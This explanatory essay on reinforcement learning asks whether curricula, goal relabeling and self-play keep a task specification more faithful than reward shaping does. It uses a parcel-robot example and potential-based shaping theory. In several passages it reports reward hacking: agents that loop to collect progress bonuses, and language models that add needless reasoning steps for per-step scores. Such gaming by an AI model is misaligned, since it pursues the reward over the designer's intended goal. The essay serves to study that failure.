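# Do curricula, goal relabeling and self-play keep a task specification more faithful than reward shaping?

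## The claim that an untouched reward preserves the designer's intent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward over time. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2025) describes the reward function as something the user defines to encourage a desired behavior, so on this account the designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should do.

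Many natural reward functions give an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. For example, the designer of a robot that carries parcels around a housing estate wants them delivered, so the robot earns +1 when a parcel reaches the customer's door and 0 at every other moment. This is called a sparse reward. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and if it finds the right door once in a hundred thousand trips, almost every trip earns 0. Because the reward is the same for every failed trip, the robot hardly improves.

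The designer can add rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping, or leave the reward alone and change what the robot practices on, through a curriculum, relabeled goals or self-play. These last three methods all change the training distribution, which is how often each starting point, destination, street layout or opponent occurs in training. (The deployment distribution is how often each occurs in actual use.) Researchers often recommend changing the training distribution rather than the reward, partly because an unchanged reward seems to preserve what the designer meant. This seems obvious, and they rarely argue for it.

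### One robot, four kinds of training

Under reward shaping, the designer adds a small bonus when the robot gets closer to its goal, say 0.01 for every meter. Training then uses the reward $r' = r + F$, where $r$ is the original reward and $F$ is the bonus. Even an unskilled robot collects some of the bonus, so promising trips score higher than hopeless ones. But if the bonus adds reward for each meter gained and subtracts nothing for each meter lost, the robot can keep moving one meter back and one meter forward, and a hundred such laps give as much reward as a delivery. In Murphy's soccer example, an agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

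A curriculum is a choice or ordering of training situations, usually from easy to hard. The robot keeps its +1 and gets no bonus, but its first trips begin a step or two from the door, where even random movement often succeeds, and later trips begin farther away. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) automates this. The procedure starts from a single state in which the task is already done and takes short random walks from it to find nearby starting points. It trains the agent from those points, keeps the ones from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always, and takes new random walks from them. The designer has to be able to place the robot anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but tedious on a street.

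A designer can also make the environment easier. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) call this environment shaping in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*. One of their simulated agents has to catch deer. Early in its life, it meets docile deer that walk toward it. Once it has eaten those, only deer that run away are left.

Goal relabeling works on the record of a finished trip. It needs a policy that takes the destination as an input, so that one policy can serve many destinations. Suppose the robot sets out for number 12 and ends up at the bakery. Training stores the trip twice, once as a trip to number 12 that earned 0 and once as a trip to the bakery that earned +1. The second entry is valid in one respect. The destination affects which way the robot turns but not how the streets are laid out, so the same turns would have led to the bakery under either order. Andrychowicz, Wolski and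 colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay* and illustrated it with a hockey player who misses the net on the right and still learns how to hit a net standing farther to the right.

The same idea has now been applied to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to put a green container in a bowl may put the tape there instead. A model that interprets video then writes an instruction that the attempt did satisfy. A designer can also change the prompt before the attempt. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) does this in training to help language models produce good attempts at hard problems, and presents the method as the mirror image of relabeling.

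Self-play means training against, or together with, current or past copies of the agent itself. The designer adds a rival robot, a copy of the first, that tries to carry the same parcel to a different door. The first robot still earns +1 when the parcel reaches its own customer, but it now has to get past an opponent that improves as it does, so the task gets harder. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar contest. Two simulated bodies face each other, each with a goal on the opposite side, and the first to reach its goal gains 1,000 points while the other loses 1,000.

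### The argument and its advocates

Written out, the case for the last three methods has three premises:

1. Shaping changes the reward function, and so can change the task.
2. Curricula, relabeling and self-play leave the reward function alone.
3. An unchanged reward function means an unchanged task.

It follows that the alternatives are more faithful to what the designer wanted. The papers that introduced these methods more often contain parts of this argument than all of it.

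Andrychowicz and colleagues come close to making this claim. Much of their argument is about saving labor. They want to "avoid the need for complicated reward engineering", which takes expertise in reinforcement learning as well as knowledge of the task, and they cite a robot that stacks one brick on another using a cost function of five terms that need careful weighting. A method could save all of that work and still teach the wrong thing. But they also question the fidelity of shaped rewards. They complain of a "huge discrepancy" between the shaped reward and the condition for success, and they suspect that shaped rewards are often "a compromise on the metric we truly care about". Instead of shaping, they propose "a different solution which does not require any domain knowledge".

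Florensa and colleagues write that they "avoid all reward engineering", and explain why with the example of a robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to set the ring down beside the peg and never discovers that it must first lift the ring over the top. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) states the concern more generally, saying that a hand-designed reward "may bias the policy", and uses a yes-or-no reward with relabeling instead.

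Co-Reyes and colleagues study how the environment can help an agent learn "instead of modifying the agent's reward function". They recommend a sparse reward as "unbiased and easy to measure" because the best policy for a shaped reward may not be the best policy for the original one, which is almost exactly the argument's first premise. They are more careful than the bare argument, though, because they distinguish the training environment from the testing environment and always test in the original.

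The self-play literature emphasizes skills that nobody had to describe. Bansal and colleagues report behavior "for which it may be difficult to engineer a reward". In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, and they stress that the reward has no term for the boxes or ramps. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on an online strategy game, says its win-or-lose reward "needs no hand-designed game knowledge". This is a strong position in a game, because winning is the task.

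The claim is weaker when the game is a proxy for another goal. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues have language models play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against themselves, and present this as a way to avoid "domain-specific reward engineering". Their goal is to improve the models' general reasoning. The reward for winning at poker stays untouched, but it never specified that goal, so leaving it alone cannot preserve what the designers intended.

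The first premise has wide support. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) notes that careless shaping "can alter the definition of the task", and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, warns that each added component is "a new surface that the policy can potentially exploit". But potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in a score assigned to each state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

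The second premise needs qualifying. Self-play matches the opponent to the robot's level, but it does not supply a first success, and two beginners can wander the estate all day without either delivering anything. Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem. They concede that engineered rewards would defeat the purpose of competitive training, but they still start with shaping rewards for behaviors such as standing up and moving toward the goal, which they reduce to zero over roughly the first tenth of training or a little more.

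Relabeling is another case where an untouched reward may not preserve the designer's intent. The rule "+1 for reaching the destination" stays the same, but the robot now collects +1 for reaching the bakery, where no customer ordered anything. Xu and colleagues say that the original training objective is unchanged. That is true of that term in their formula, but they add a second term for the relabeled instructions, which need not come from the set of tasks the designer posed. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2021) states that relabeling encourages the agent to finish the relabeled tasks and sometimes keeps it from learning the original ones.

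The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which researchers seldom state. Florensa and colleagues state it when explaining why they may train from different starting points than the ones they care about. They write that an optimal policy for one set of starts is also optimal for another, as long as both cover the same states. Their claim that the task is unchanged therefore depends on this shared coverage.

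### Why the situations belong to the specification

A reward function gives a number for one event. It does not give a verdict on a whole policy until somebody fixes the situations in which the policy will run. Let $x$ stand for a situation, such as a starting point together with a door, a street layout and perhaps a rival, and let $D$ be the distribution from which training draws it. If $R(\pi, x)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in situation $x$, then training tries to maximize

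$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[R(\pi, x)],$$

the average of $R$ over the situations, each weighted by how often it comes up. The reward function sits inside $R$. The designer chooses $D$ as well, or lets a piece of software choose it, and $J_D$ depends on both. One can call $J_D$ the implicit objective: what training in fact maximizes once the training distribution counts along with the reward.

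The best policy can depend on $D$. Suppose the robot has two routes to the door. The courtyard route works only when the back gate is unlocked, which the robot cannot tell in advance. The street route is longer, and the battery lasts long enough on 80 percent of trips, whether or not the gate is unlocked. To make practice easy, the designer leaves the gate unlocked on 90 percent of training trips. The courtyard route then earns 0.9 on average and the street route 0.8, so the best policy takes the courtyard. On the estate where the robot will be used, the gate is unlocked half the time, so the courtyard route earns 0.5 on average and the street route still earns 0.8. The policy that was best in training is now the worse choice, even though the reward was +1 at the door in both places and nobody added a bonus.

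If the robot could have seen the gate from its starting point, one policy could have picked the better route every time, and the proportions would not have mattered. So changing the training distribution can change the task, though it doesn't always, and the third premise is false as it stands.

Researchers who build such systems already recognize that the training environment helps specify the task. DeepMind (2020) counts as task specification "not only reward design, but also the choice of training environment". *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) lists rewards, starting states, goals and simulator physics together as things engineers shape to make a task learnable. Baker and colleagues note that when one agent finds a successful new strategy, it "changes the implicit task distribution" that other agents have to solve. Even Co-Reyes and colleagues, who change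 the environment to avoid changing the reward, suggest that an environment's structure can help specify skills. That structure can therefore also specify them badly. A specification error is any gap between what the designer wants and what the whole training setup favors, whether it comes from the reward or from the situations the agent trains in.

### Faithful in objective, faithful in result

The argument in premises uses "faithful" in two senses without distinguishing them. A training setup is faithful in objective if the policy that is best in training is also best for the intended task in deployment. The robot with the unlocked gate fails this test. A setup is faithful in result if the policy that training produces pursues the intended goal in deployment. Training finds a policy that scores well but is not necessarily the best, and several quite different policies may score well.

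A setup can be faithful in objective and still produce a robot that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose that on 999 of every 1,000 training trips a yellow lamp hangs over the customer's door, and on the remaining trip it hangs over a neighbor's. A robot that heads for the right door earns an average reward of 1.000 per trip, while one that heads for the lamp earns 0.999. The first policy is the best one both in training and elsewhere, so the setup is faithful in objective. But training barely favors it, and if lamps are easier to detect than door numbers, the robot may well learn to follow the lamp instead. On an estate where only half the lamps hang over the right door, that robot will still navigate skillfully but will take half the parcels to the wrong address. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and DeepMind (2022) points out that it can occur even when the specification is correct.

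A reward can also be unfaithful in objective yet produce a faithful result. For example, a progress bonus may reward shuttling back and forth, but a robot that never discovers this may still deliver parcels perfectly well. The ring beside the peg, which Florensa and colleagues cite against shaping, is arguably a failure of result rather than objective. The distance is smallest when the ring sits at the bottom of the peg, so given enough time the best policy for that reward does insert the ring, but training gets stuck before reaching that policy.

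*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar distinction. It presents a set of small test worlds, each with a performance function that measures the intended behavior and is hidden from the agent. A problem is one of specification if the visible reward differs from that function, and one of robustness if the two agree. The unlocked gate is a robustness problem by this definition, because the reward at the door is correct. It becomes a specification problem if the training distribution counts as part of the specification, because the designer set the gate and the robot learned the best policy for that gate.

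## What reward shaping changes, in theory and in direct comparisons

Reward shaping changes the reward function, but only some shaping bonuses change the task. The case for curricula, relabeling and self-play starts from the risk that a bonus will change it.

### A loop and its repair

Suppose the parcel robot starts on a straight street, three steps from the customer's door. It earns +1 for a delivery, which ends the trip. The designer again uses a one-sided bonus, now +1 for every step closer to the door and nothing for a step back. Training discounts later rewards, as most reinforcement learning does, so a reward that arrives after $t$ further steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.9.

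A robot that walks straight to the door collects 1, then 1, then 2 (the last bonus plus the delivery), for a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.52$. A robot that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every other step, for a total of $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = 5.26$, so the best policy for this reward never delivers anything.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). A curriculum that only changes how often each level occurs cannot create a loop like this, because a lap that earns nothing in every level also earns nothing on average.

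To repair the bonus, the designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards only the discounted change in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the score be minus the number of steps to the door, so that it is $-3$ at the start and 0 at the door. The first step forward now earns $0.9 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.2$, and stepping back again earns $0.9 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.7$. The discounted totals are:

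| What the robot does | Delivery reward only | With +1 per step closer | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the door | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 to every row, so walking to the door is again the best of the three, by the same 0.81 as before. A lap of stepping forward and back still earns a bonus of about 0.57 after discounting, but the robot would have earned just as much by standing still. Correcting a common misstatement, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a cycle may earn some shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

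The constant comes from a cancellation. For any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The bonus for the first step contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the bonus for the next step, once discounted, contains $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. These cancel, as does every later pair, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If the process runs forever and the scores stay within fixed limits, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. The robot's choices don't affect where it starts, so the remaining $-\Phi(s_0)$ shifts the expected return of every policy from that start by the same constant. The ranking of policies and the gaps between their expected returns stay the same, so, as Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

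### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof covers discounted problems, as well as undiscounted ones in which every policy is certain to reach a final state, provided that the final state has a potential of zero.

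They also proved a qualified converse. A designer who knows neither how the environment works nor what its original reward is must use the potential-based form to guarantee that a bonus is safe. For any other bonus based on the state, the action and the next state, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong policy best, though it may still be harmless in the environment at hand. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a result similar to the main theorem to Porteus in 1975, and add that Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar converse under weaker assumptions.

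The designer uses knowledge of the task to choose the score. In one of the 1999 experiments, as Klassen describes them, an agent crosses a grid on which each attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each state's score is the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The ideal score would be the return that an optimal policy can expect from that state. This would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need for training, so in practice the score is a guess. A bad guess can waste a lot of training time, but the theorem guarantees that it cannot change which policy is best.

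Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made the idea of a guess precise. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the entry toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives the potential-based bonus with an agent that receives no bonus but whose table starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$. If $\Delta(s,a)$ is the amount by which an entry has changed so far, and both tables otherwise start from zero, the error that drives the next change is

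$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \Delta(s',a') - \Delta(s,a)$$

for both agents. For one of them the $\Phi$ terms come from the bonus, and for the other they come from the starting values. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore always change by the same amounts. They keep differing by $\Phi(s)$, but that difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that compares actions with one another chooses the same way from either table.

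In this setting, then, a potential-based bonus amounts to a set of initial value estimates that experience later corrects. People hope for something similar from a curriculum, which is also supposed to make learning easier without changing the goal. But Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once.

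The equivalence is exact when a learner stores its values in a table and chooses actions by comparing them, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2025), whose experiments Bahrpeyma reviews, found that adding the same number to every score measurably improved learning in neural networks, although in the idealized theory such a shift makes no difference. The theorem shows that shaping keeps the objective faithful, but it does not determine which policy training will reach.

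### Where the guarantee needs care

The cancellation leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ when a trip ends, and the robot can influence where it ends. Suppose the door is 6 meters away in a straight line, and the score $\Phi$ is the number of meters the robot has gained since the start. A path of 5 steps leads to a ditch 1 meter from the door, where the robot gets stuck and the trip ends. The proper route takes 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery is worth 0.14 plus a shaping term of $0.9^{20} \times 6 = 0.73$, for a total of 0.86. Ending in the ditch gives $0.9^5 \times 5 = 2.95$. The best policy now drives into the ditch, even though the bonus has the potential-based form at every step.

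*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this problem and Grześ's 2017 remedy, which sets the score to zero wherever an episode ends. The ditch is then worth 0 and the delivery 0.14, as they were without the bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this remedy. If the only reward is at the goal, every failed trip from the same start has the same total return, however close it came to the goal. An algorithm that learns only from each trip's total would gain nothing from the bonus. The bonus can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, because it arrives early in the trip. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* instead leaves the final scores at their ordinary values, accepting a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

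A score that changes during training also needs care. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the cancellation survives if each step uses the score in force when the agent leaves a state and the score in force when it arrives at the next:

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

Many algorithms store old steps and train on them again later, which Bahrpeyma shows can break the guarantee. If the program keeps the old score for the state the agent left and recomputes only the score for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current score restores the original form, but then the agent faces a new shaped problem each time the score changes. If the score also depends on the agent's own estimates, as it does in many recent methods, the proof applies to an enlarged problem that includes those estimates, not to the original task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving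 Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Behboudian and colleagues that one method of converting an arbitrary bonus into potential-based form could alter the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training instead.

Even with these limits, the theorem gives shaping a guarantee that curricula and relabeling lack. Bahrpeyma sorts training methods by how they treat the task reward and applies the shaping guarantees only to methods that add a bonus to it. A method that changes the training distribution needs its own proof. Shaping in general can change the task, but the best-understood kind comes with a stronger assurance than the methods people recommend instead.

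Many bonuses in current use don't have that form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards generated by language models and states that they carry no such guarantee. It adds that a one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose the parcel robot earns +1 once for passing the garden gate and +1 for a delivery. A route through the gate that delivers half the time earns 1.5 on average, which is more than the 1 earned by a route that avoids the gate and always delivers.

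Like agents that loop to collect shaping rewards, language models trained with a score on each reasoning step can earn reward for steps that don't help solve the task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that several studies report models inserting many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce thinking steps but no solutions, because thinking steps scored well and training added up the scores. *SHAPE* (2026) instead rewards the change in a potential, but it varies the discount with segment length to encourage short reasoning. The theorem requires the task's own discount factor, so its guarantee does not apply to *SHAPE* without further argument.

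### Changing the environment or changing the reward

Co-Reyes and colleagues carried out the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They used five simulated tasks:

- hunting, in which the agent picks up an axe and then catches a deer;
- scavenging, in which it finds food while predators chase it;
- salad-making, in which it gathers lettuce and carrots and combines them;
- a factory, in which it takes wood and metal from other workers and makes an axe;
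- a food collector, in which it eats green spheres and avoids poisonous red ones.

Each agent learned in a single long life, without ever returning to a starting position, and earned 100 each time it completed the task. Some agents had only this sparse reward but lived in a world that was helpful at first, with resources close by or workers who came to meet them. Others lived in the ordinary world with one of two shaped rewards. The first subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal and added 1 for picking up a needed resource. The second, called one-time shaping, added 1 for picking up a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. Every version was trained with 10 random seeds and tested in 100 worlds without the extra help. The agents from the helpful worlds did better on all five tasks, most clearly in hunting and in the factory.

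Part of the reason is that the agent succeeds sooner. In the factory task, an agent that acts at random needs 908 steps on average to earn its first reward in the ordinary world and 407 in the helpful one, though both figures vary widely from run to run. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the reduction can be much larger when a task has several parts. Suppose an agent has six actions, and the task has three parts of four correct moves each. A random agent completes all twelve moves about once in $6^{12}$ attempts, or roughly 2 billion. If the world first supplies everything except the last part, then everything except the last two, and finally nothing, the agent needs three searches of about $6^4 = 1{,}296$ attempts each.

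The shaped rewards produced odd behavior. In the factory, an agent with the one-time reward took the metal and kept dropping it and picking it up until time ran out. In the hunting task, another agent took the axe and stood still. An agent with the distance-based reward went up to the axe and then to the deer, but touched neither. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute these failures to biased rewards and write that improper shaping "can substantially alter the optimal policy".

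The reported numbers don't support that explanation very well. On an 8-by-8 grid, the agent is never more than 14 steps from anything, so the distance penalty is at most 0.14 per step. A successful hunt takes about 15 steps, so it incurs at most about 2 in penalties and earns 100. Hovering beside the axe earns a negative total. Standing still with the axe earns 1 and gives up the 100. Repeatedly dropping the metal loses 100 each time and brings no further bonus. (The penalty may not apply to the drop that joins wood to metal. If it does, a finished axe is worth almost nothing.) So for the most part, these agents failed to find the best policy even for the shaped reward. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a failure of result. It is a good reason to distrust those two bonuses, but weak evidence that they changed the task.

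The comparison was also uneven. Neither shaped reward was potential-based. A bonus of 1 for picking something up and a penalty of 1 for dropping it would have come close, but the penalty was 100. The helpful worlds, by contrast, turned back into the original ones, as the hunting world does when the docile deer run out. The paper's proof assumes that the last training environment is the same as the test environment, which keeps the task intact. If docile deer had kept arriving throughout training, the agent might never have learned to chase anything.

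Learning without resets may also have favored the helpful worlds, since agents in the ordinary worlds often got stuck in corners. In one comparison, making the world more random, with no help toward the goal, raised the share of tests solved from 0 to 70 percent. But the lack of resets can't be the whole explanation, because in a version of the axe-making task with added walls, agents with resets also did better in the helpful world than with shaped rewards, and by a larger margin.

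In *Comparing Reward Shaping, Visual Hints, and Curriculum Learning*, Pocius, Isele and colleagues (2018) tested reward shaping and curricula on a Minecraft agent that had to walk through two rooms to a target. They trained it on two practice layouts, A and B, in the orders AA, AB, BA and BB, with or without blue floor tiles as hints, and with or without a shaped reward that fell with distance from the target. They tested each of the 16 resulting networks in 120 rooms and concluded that the choice of practice rooms mattered most, especially in combination with the tiles, and that shaping mattered less.

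The figures leave doubt about how much less the distance penalty helped. The choice of practice rooms alone accounted for under 2 percent of the variation in how far from the target the agent ended up. Its combination with the tiles accounted for about 3 percent, and roughly nine-tenths of the variation remained unexplained. Only one network was trained for each combination, so it is hard to tell a good method from a lucky training run. Every network also had some kind of curriculum, so the experiment compares curricula with one another, not with practice on the final task alone. The shaped reward was again not potential-based. At most, the experiment shows that one distance penalty helped less than a good choice of rooms in one navigation task.

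In a newer comparison on robot arms, *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break a long task into subtasks, such as opening a microwave, picking up a plate, putting it inside and closing the door. The model also describes how each subtask can vary and which versions are harder, and standard curriculum software then chooses what the robot practices. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and 0 otherwise. On five tasks, robots trained this way had higher success rates than robots trained with dense rewards designed by human experts.

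Heravi and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid reward engineering. It removes the need to weigh distances against contact forces, but the language model chooses the subgoals, and each subgoal comes with its own reward. If the model wrote "plate near the microwave" instead of "plate inside", the robot would learn the wrong subtask even though the reward was sparse. The result supports using sparse subgoals with a curriculum rather than dense rewards written by hand. It provides little evidence about whether to leave the designer's original reward unchanged, because the robot was not training on that reward alone.

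Some of the advantage of curricula in these experiments probably comes from the agent getting too little reward to learn from without one. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a mathematically solvable model in which an agent has to choose a number close to a target. When the reward falls off smoothly with distance, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the initial error, and a curriculum barely helps. When the agent earns almost nothing unless it lands near the target, learning time can grow exponentially with the square of the initial error. By their formula for the simplest case, starting six target-widths away instead of three makes learning take roughly 100,000 times as long, and a curriculum may then be the only way to learn.

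On this account, a curriculum and a dense reward serve much the same purpose, so an agent that has one may gain little from the other. A fair comparison would use the same knowledge of the task to build a curriculum and a potential-based shaping reward, train one agent with each, and test both on the original task. Neither Co-Reyes and colleagues nor Pocius and colleagues ran this comparison.

### Rewards that change in stages

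Vastola and colleagues also found that agents can learn to quit. If effort reduces reward and success is rare, doing nothing may earn more reward than any similar behavior, so training settles on doing nothing. Robots with several objectives have the same problem. For example, a robot arm that loses reward for using energy can avoid the whole penalty by not moving.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, address this by changing the reward during training. Their full reward is

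$$r_w = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{base}} + w\, r_{\text{aux}},$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ covers the task and $r_{\text{aux}}$ covers qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. Training begins with $w = 0$. Once progress on the task levels off, the software gradually raises $w$ to the value the designer wants. They compared this with training on the full reward from the beginning. On four manipulation tasks with $w = 0.25$, the success rate rose from 62.1 to 97.6 percent, and for a mobile robot it rose from 52.4 to 65.8 percent. The staged version was also less sensitive to the choice of $w$, which designers otherwise have to tune by trial and error. Each result rests on only three random seeds, but the manipulation gap is large.

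Both groups of robots finished training on the designer's full reward, but the group that had first trained on an incomplete reward completed the task more often. In this comparison, then, leaving the full reward untouched from the start gave the less faithful result.

Rewarding a task in stages can leave a policy stuck on an intermediate goal. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends rewarding progress toward the goal early on and then gradually reducing that reward, but warns that a careless change can leave a policy "optimized for an intermediate objective". *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes a robot that has to move its gripper to four points in order. In one version, the robot kept the maximum reward for every stage it had finished. It stayed at the third point for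 about 3,000 rounds of training because the new reward was small compared with those from earlier stages. In another version, finishing a stage cut its reward to the minimum, and the robot never got past the first point because moving on meant giving up a reward it had learned to earn. The paper's method adjusts the size of each stage's reward during training, which led the robot to complete the task faster and more often.

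Training stages can also change the reward and the situations together. *Dex4D* (2026) trains a robot hand in three stages. In the first two, the only objects are bottles, and the reward depends partly on how close the hand's palm and fingers are to the object. In the last stage, which takes up half of the training steps, the hand practices on every category of object, and the closeness rewards are removed, much as the docile deer are. The penalty for large actions also becomes five times as heavy, and the penalty for curling the fingers ten times as heavy. But the last stage still gives a dense reward for bringing the object near its goal, so the hand never trains on success alone.

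## When a curriculum changes which policy is best

The parcel robot learned the wrong route because its curriculum had too many trips where the gate was unlocked. Many other curricula don't cause this problem, and a line of algebra helps distinguish them from the ones that do.

### A curriculum as a change of reward

Let $Q$ be the deployment distribution, $P$ the training distribution and $R(\pi,x)$, as before, the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $x$. (A level is one concrete version of the environment, such as one street layout with one destination.) Multiplying and dividing each term of the training objective by $Q(x)$ gives

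$$J_P(\pi) = \sum_x P(x)\,R(\pi,x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,R(\pi,x).$$

The sum on the right is an average over the deployment distribution, with each level's return multiplied by $P(x)/Q(x)$. Training on $P$ is therefore equivalent to training on $Q$ with a different reward. If a level makes up 2 percent of deployment and 20 percent of training, its return is multiplied by ten.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a similar result for algorithms that store old steps and train on them again. Drawing some steps more often has the same expected effect as drawing all steps equally and using a different loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). Uneven sampling can therefore change what the learner estimates. Suppose driving fast gives a reward of 10 on 95 percent of trips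 and -50 on the rest. A learner that minimizes the absolute error on evenly drawn trips estimates the median reward, 10. If it draws trips in proportion to their current error, it estimates the mean, 7. On one standard benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced uneven sampling with an adjusted loss and got the same performance.

A curriculum is a restricted kind of reward change because it multiplies every reward on a level by the same nonnegative factor. It therefore cannot reverse the ranking of two policies on any one level, or create a reward for an act that earns nothing, such as the robot's back-and-forth laps. A progress bonus can do both. But a curriculum can change how much a gain on one level offsets a loss on another. This applies to random sampling too. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that randomizing over a large space of simulated environments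 still requires "arbitrary distributional assumptions".

The identity holds only if every training level also occurs in deployment, since otherwise it divides by zero. Changing the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to outcomes, creates levels that don't occur in deployment. Suppose a simulator lets the parcel robot open a locked gate by ramming it. The reward is still +1 at the door, but the best policy in training now rams gates. No reweighting of real streets could make this worthwhile, because ramming doesn't open gates on any of them.

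### The icy road

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car on roads that may have ice the car cannot see. Suppose, for illustration, that driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If a share $p$ of roads is icy, driving fast earns $10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$ on average. This equals 6 when $p$ is 1 in 15, or about 6.7 percent. The car should drive fast if the share of icy roads is below that and slowly if it is above.

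Suppose 5 percent of real roads are icy, and the designer raises the share to 50 percent in training to give the car more practice on ice. In the table, "checks first" means the car tests the road surface before choosing its speed, and incurs a penalty of 2.5 for the test.

| Policy | Average return, 5% ice | Average return, 50% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 7.0 | −20 |
| Always slow | 6 | 6 |
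| Checks first, then fast on dry road and slow on ice | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Sees the ice, so fast on dry road and slow on ice | 9.8 | 8 |

If the car can neither see the ice nor check for it, driving fast is best in deployment but driving slowly is best in training. The curriculum multiplies every return on ice by 10 and every return on dry road by about 0.53, so a rare crash outweighs the benefit of driving fast on many other trips. The trained car therefore drives slowly even in fine weather.

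If the car can see the ice, how often ice occurs no longer affects which policy is best, just as frequency wouldn't matter for a robot that could see the gate. If the car can only find out by checking, frequency still matters, because whether checking is worth the 2.5 depends on how common ice is.

### When the best policy survives

The policy that sees the ice is best on each road. When one policy is best on every level, no mix of levels can make another policy beat it, because it already gets the highest possible score on each one. If the curriculum also gives some weight to every deployment level, any policy that ties with it in training must match it on each of those levels, and so is also best in deployment.

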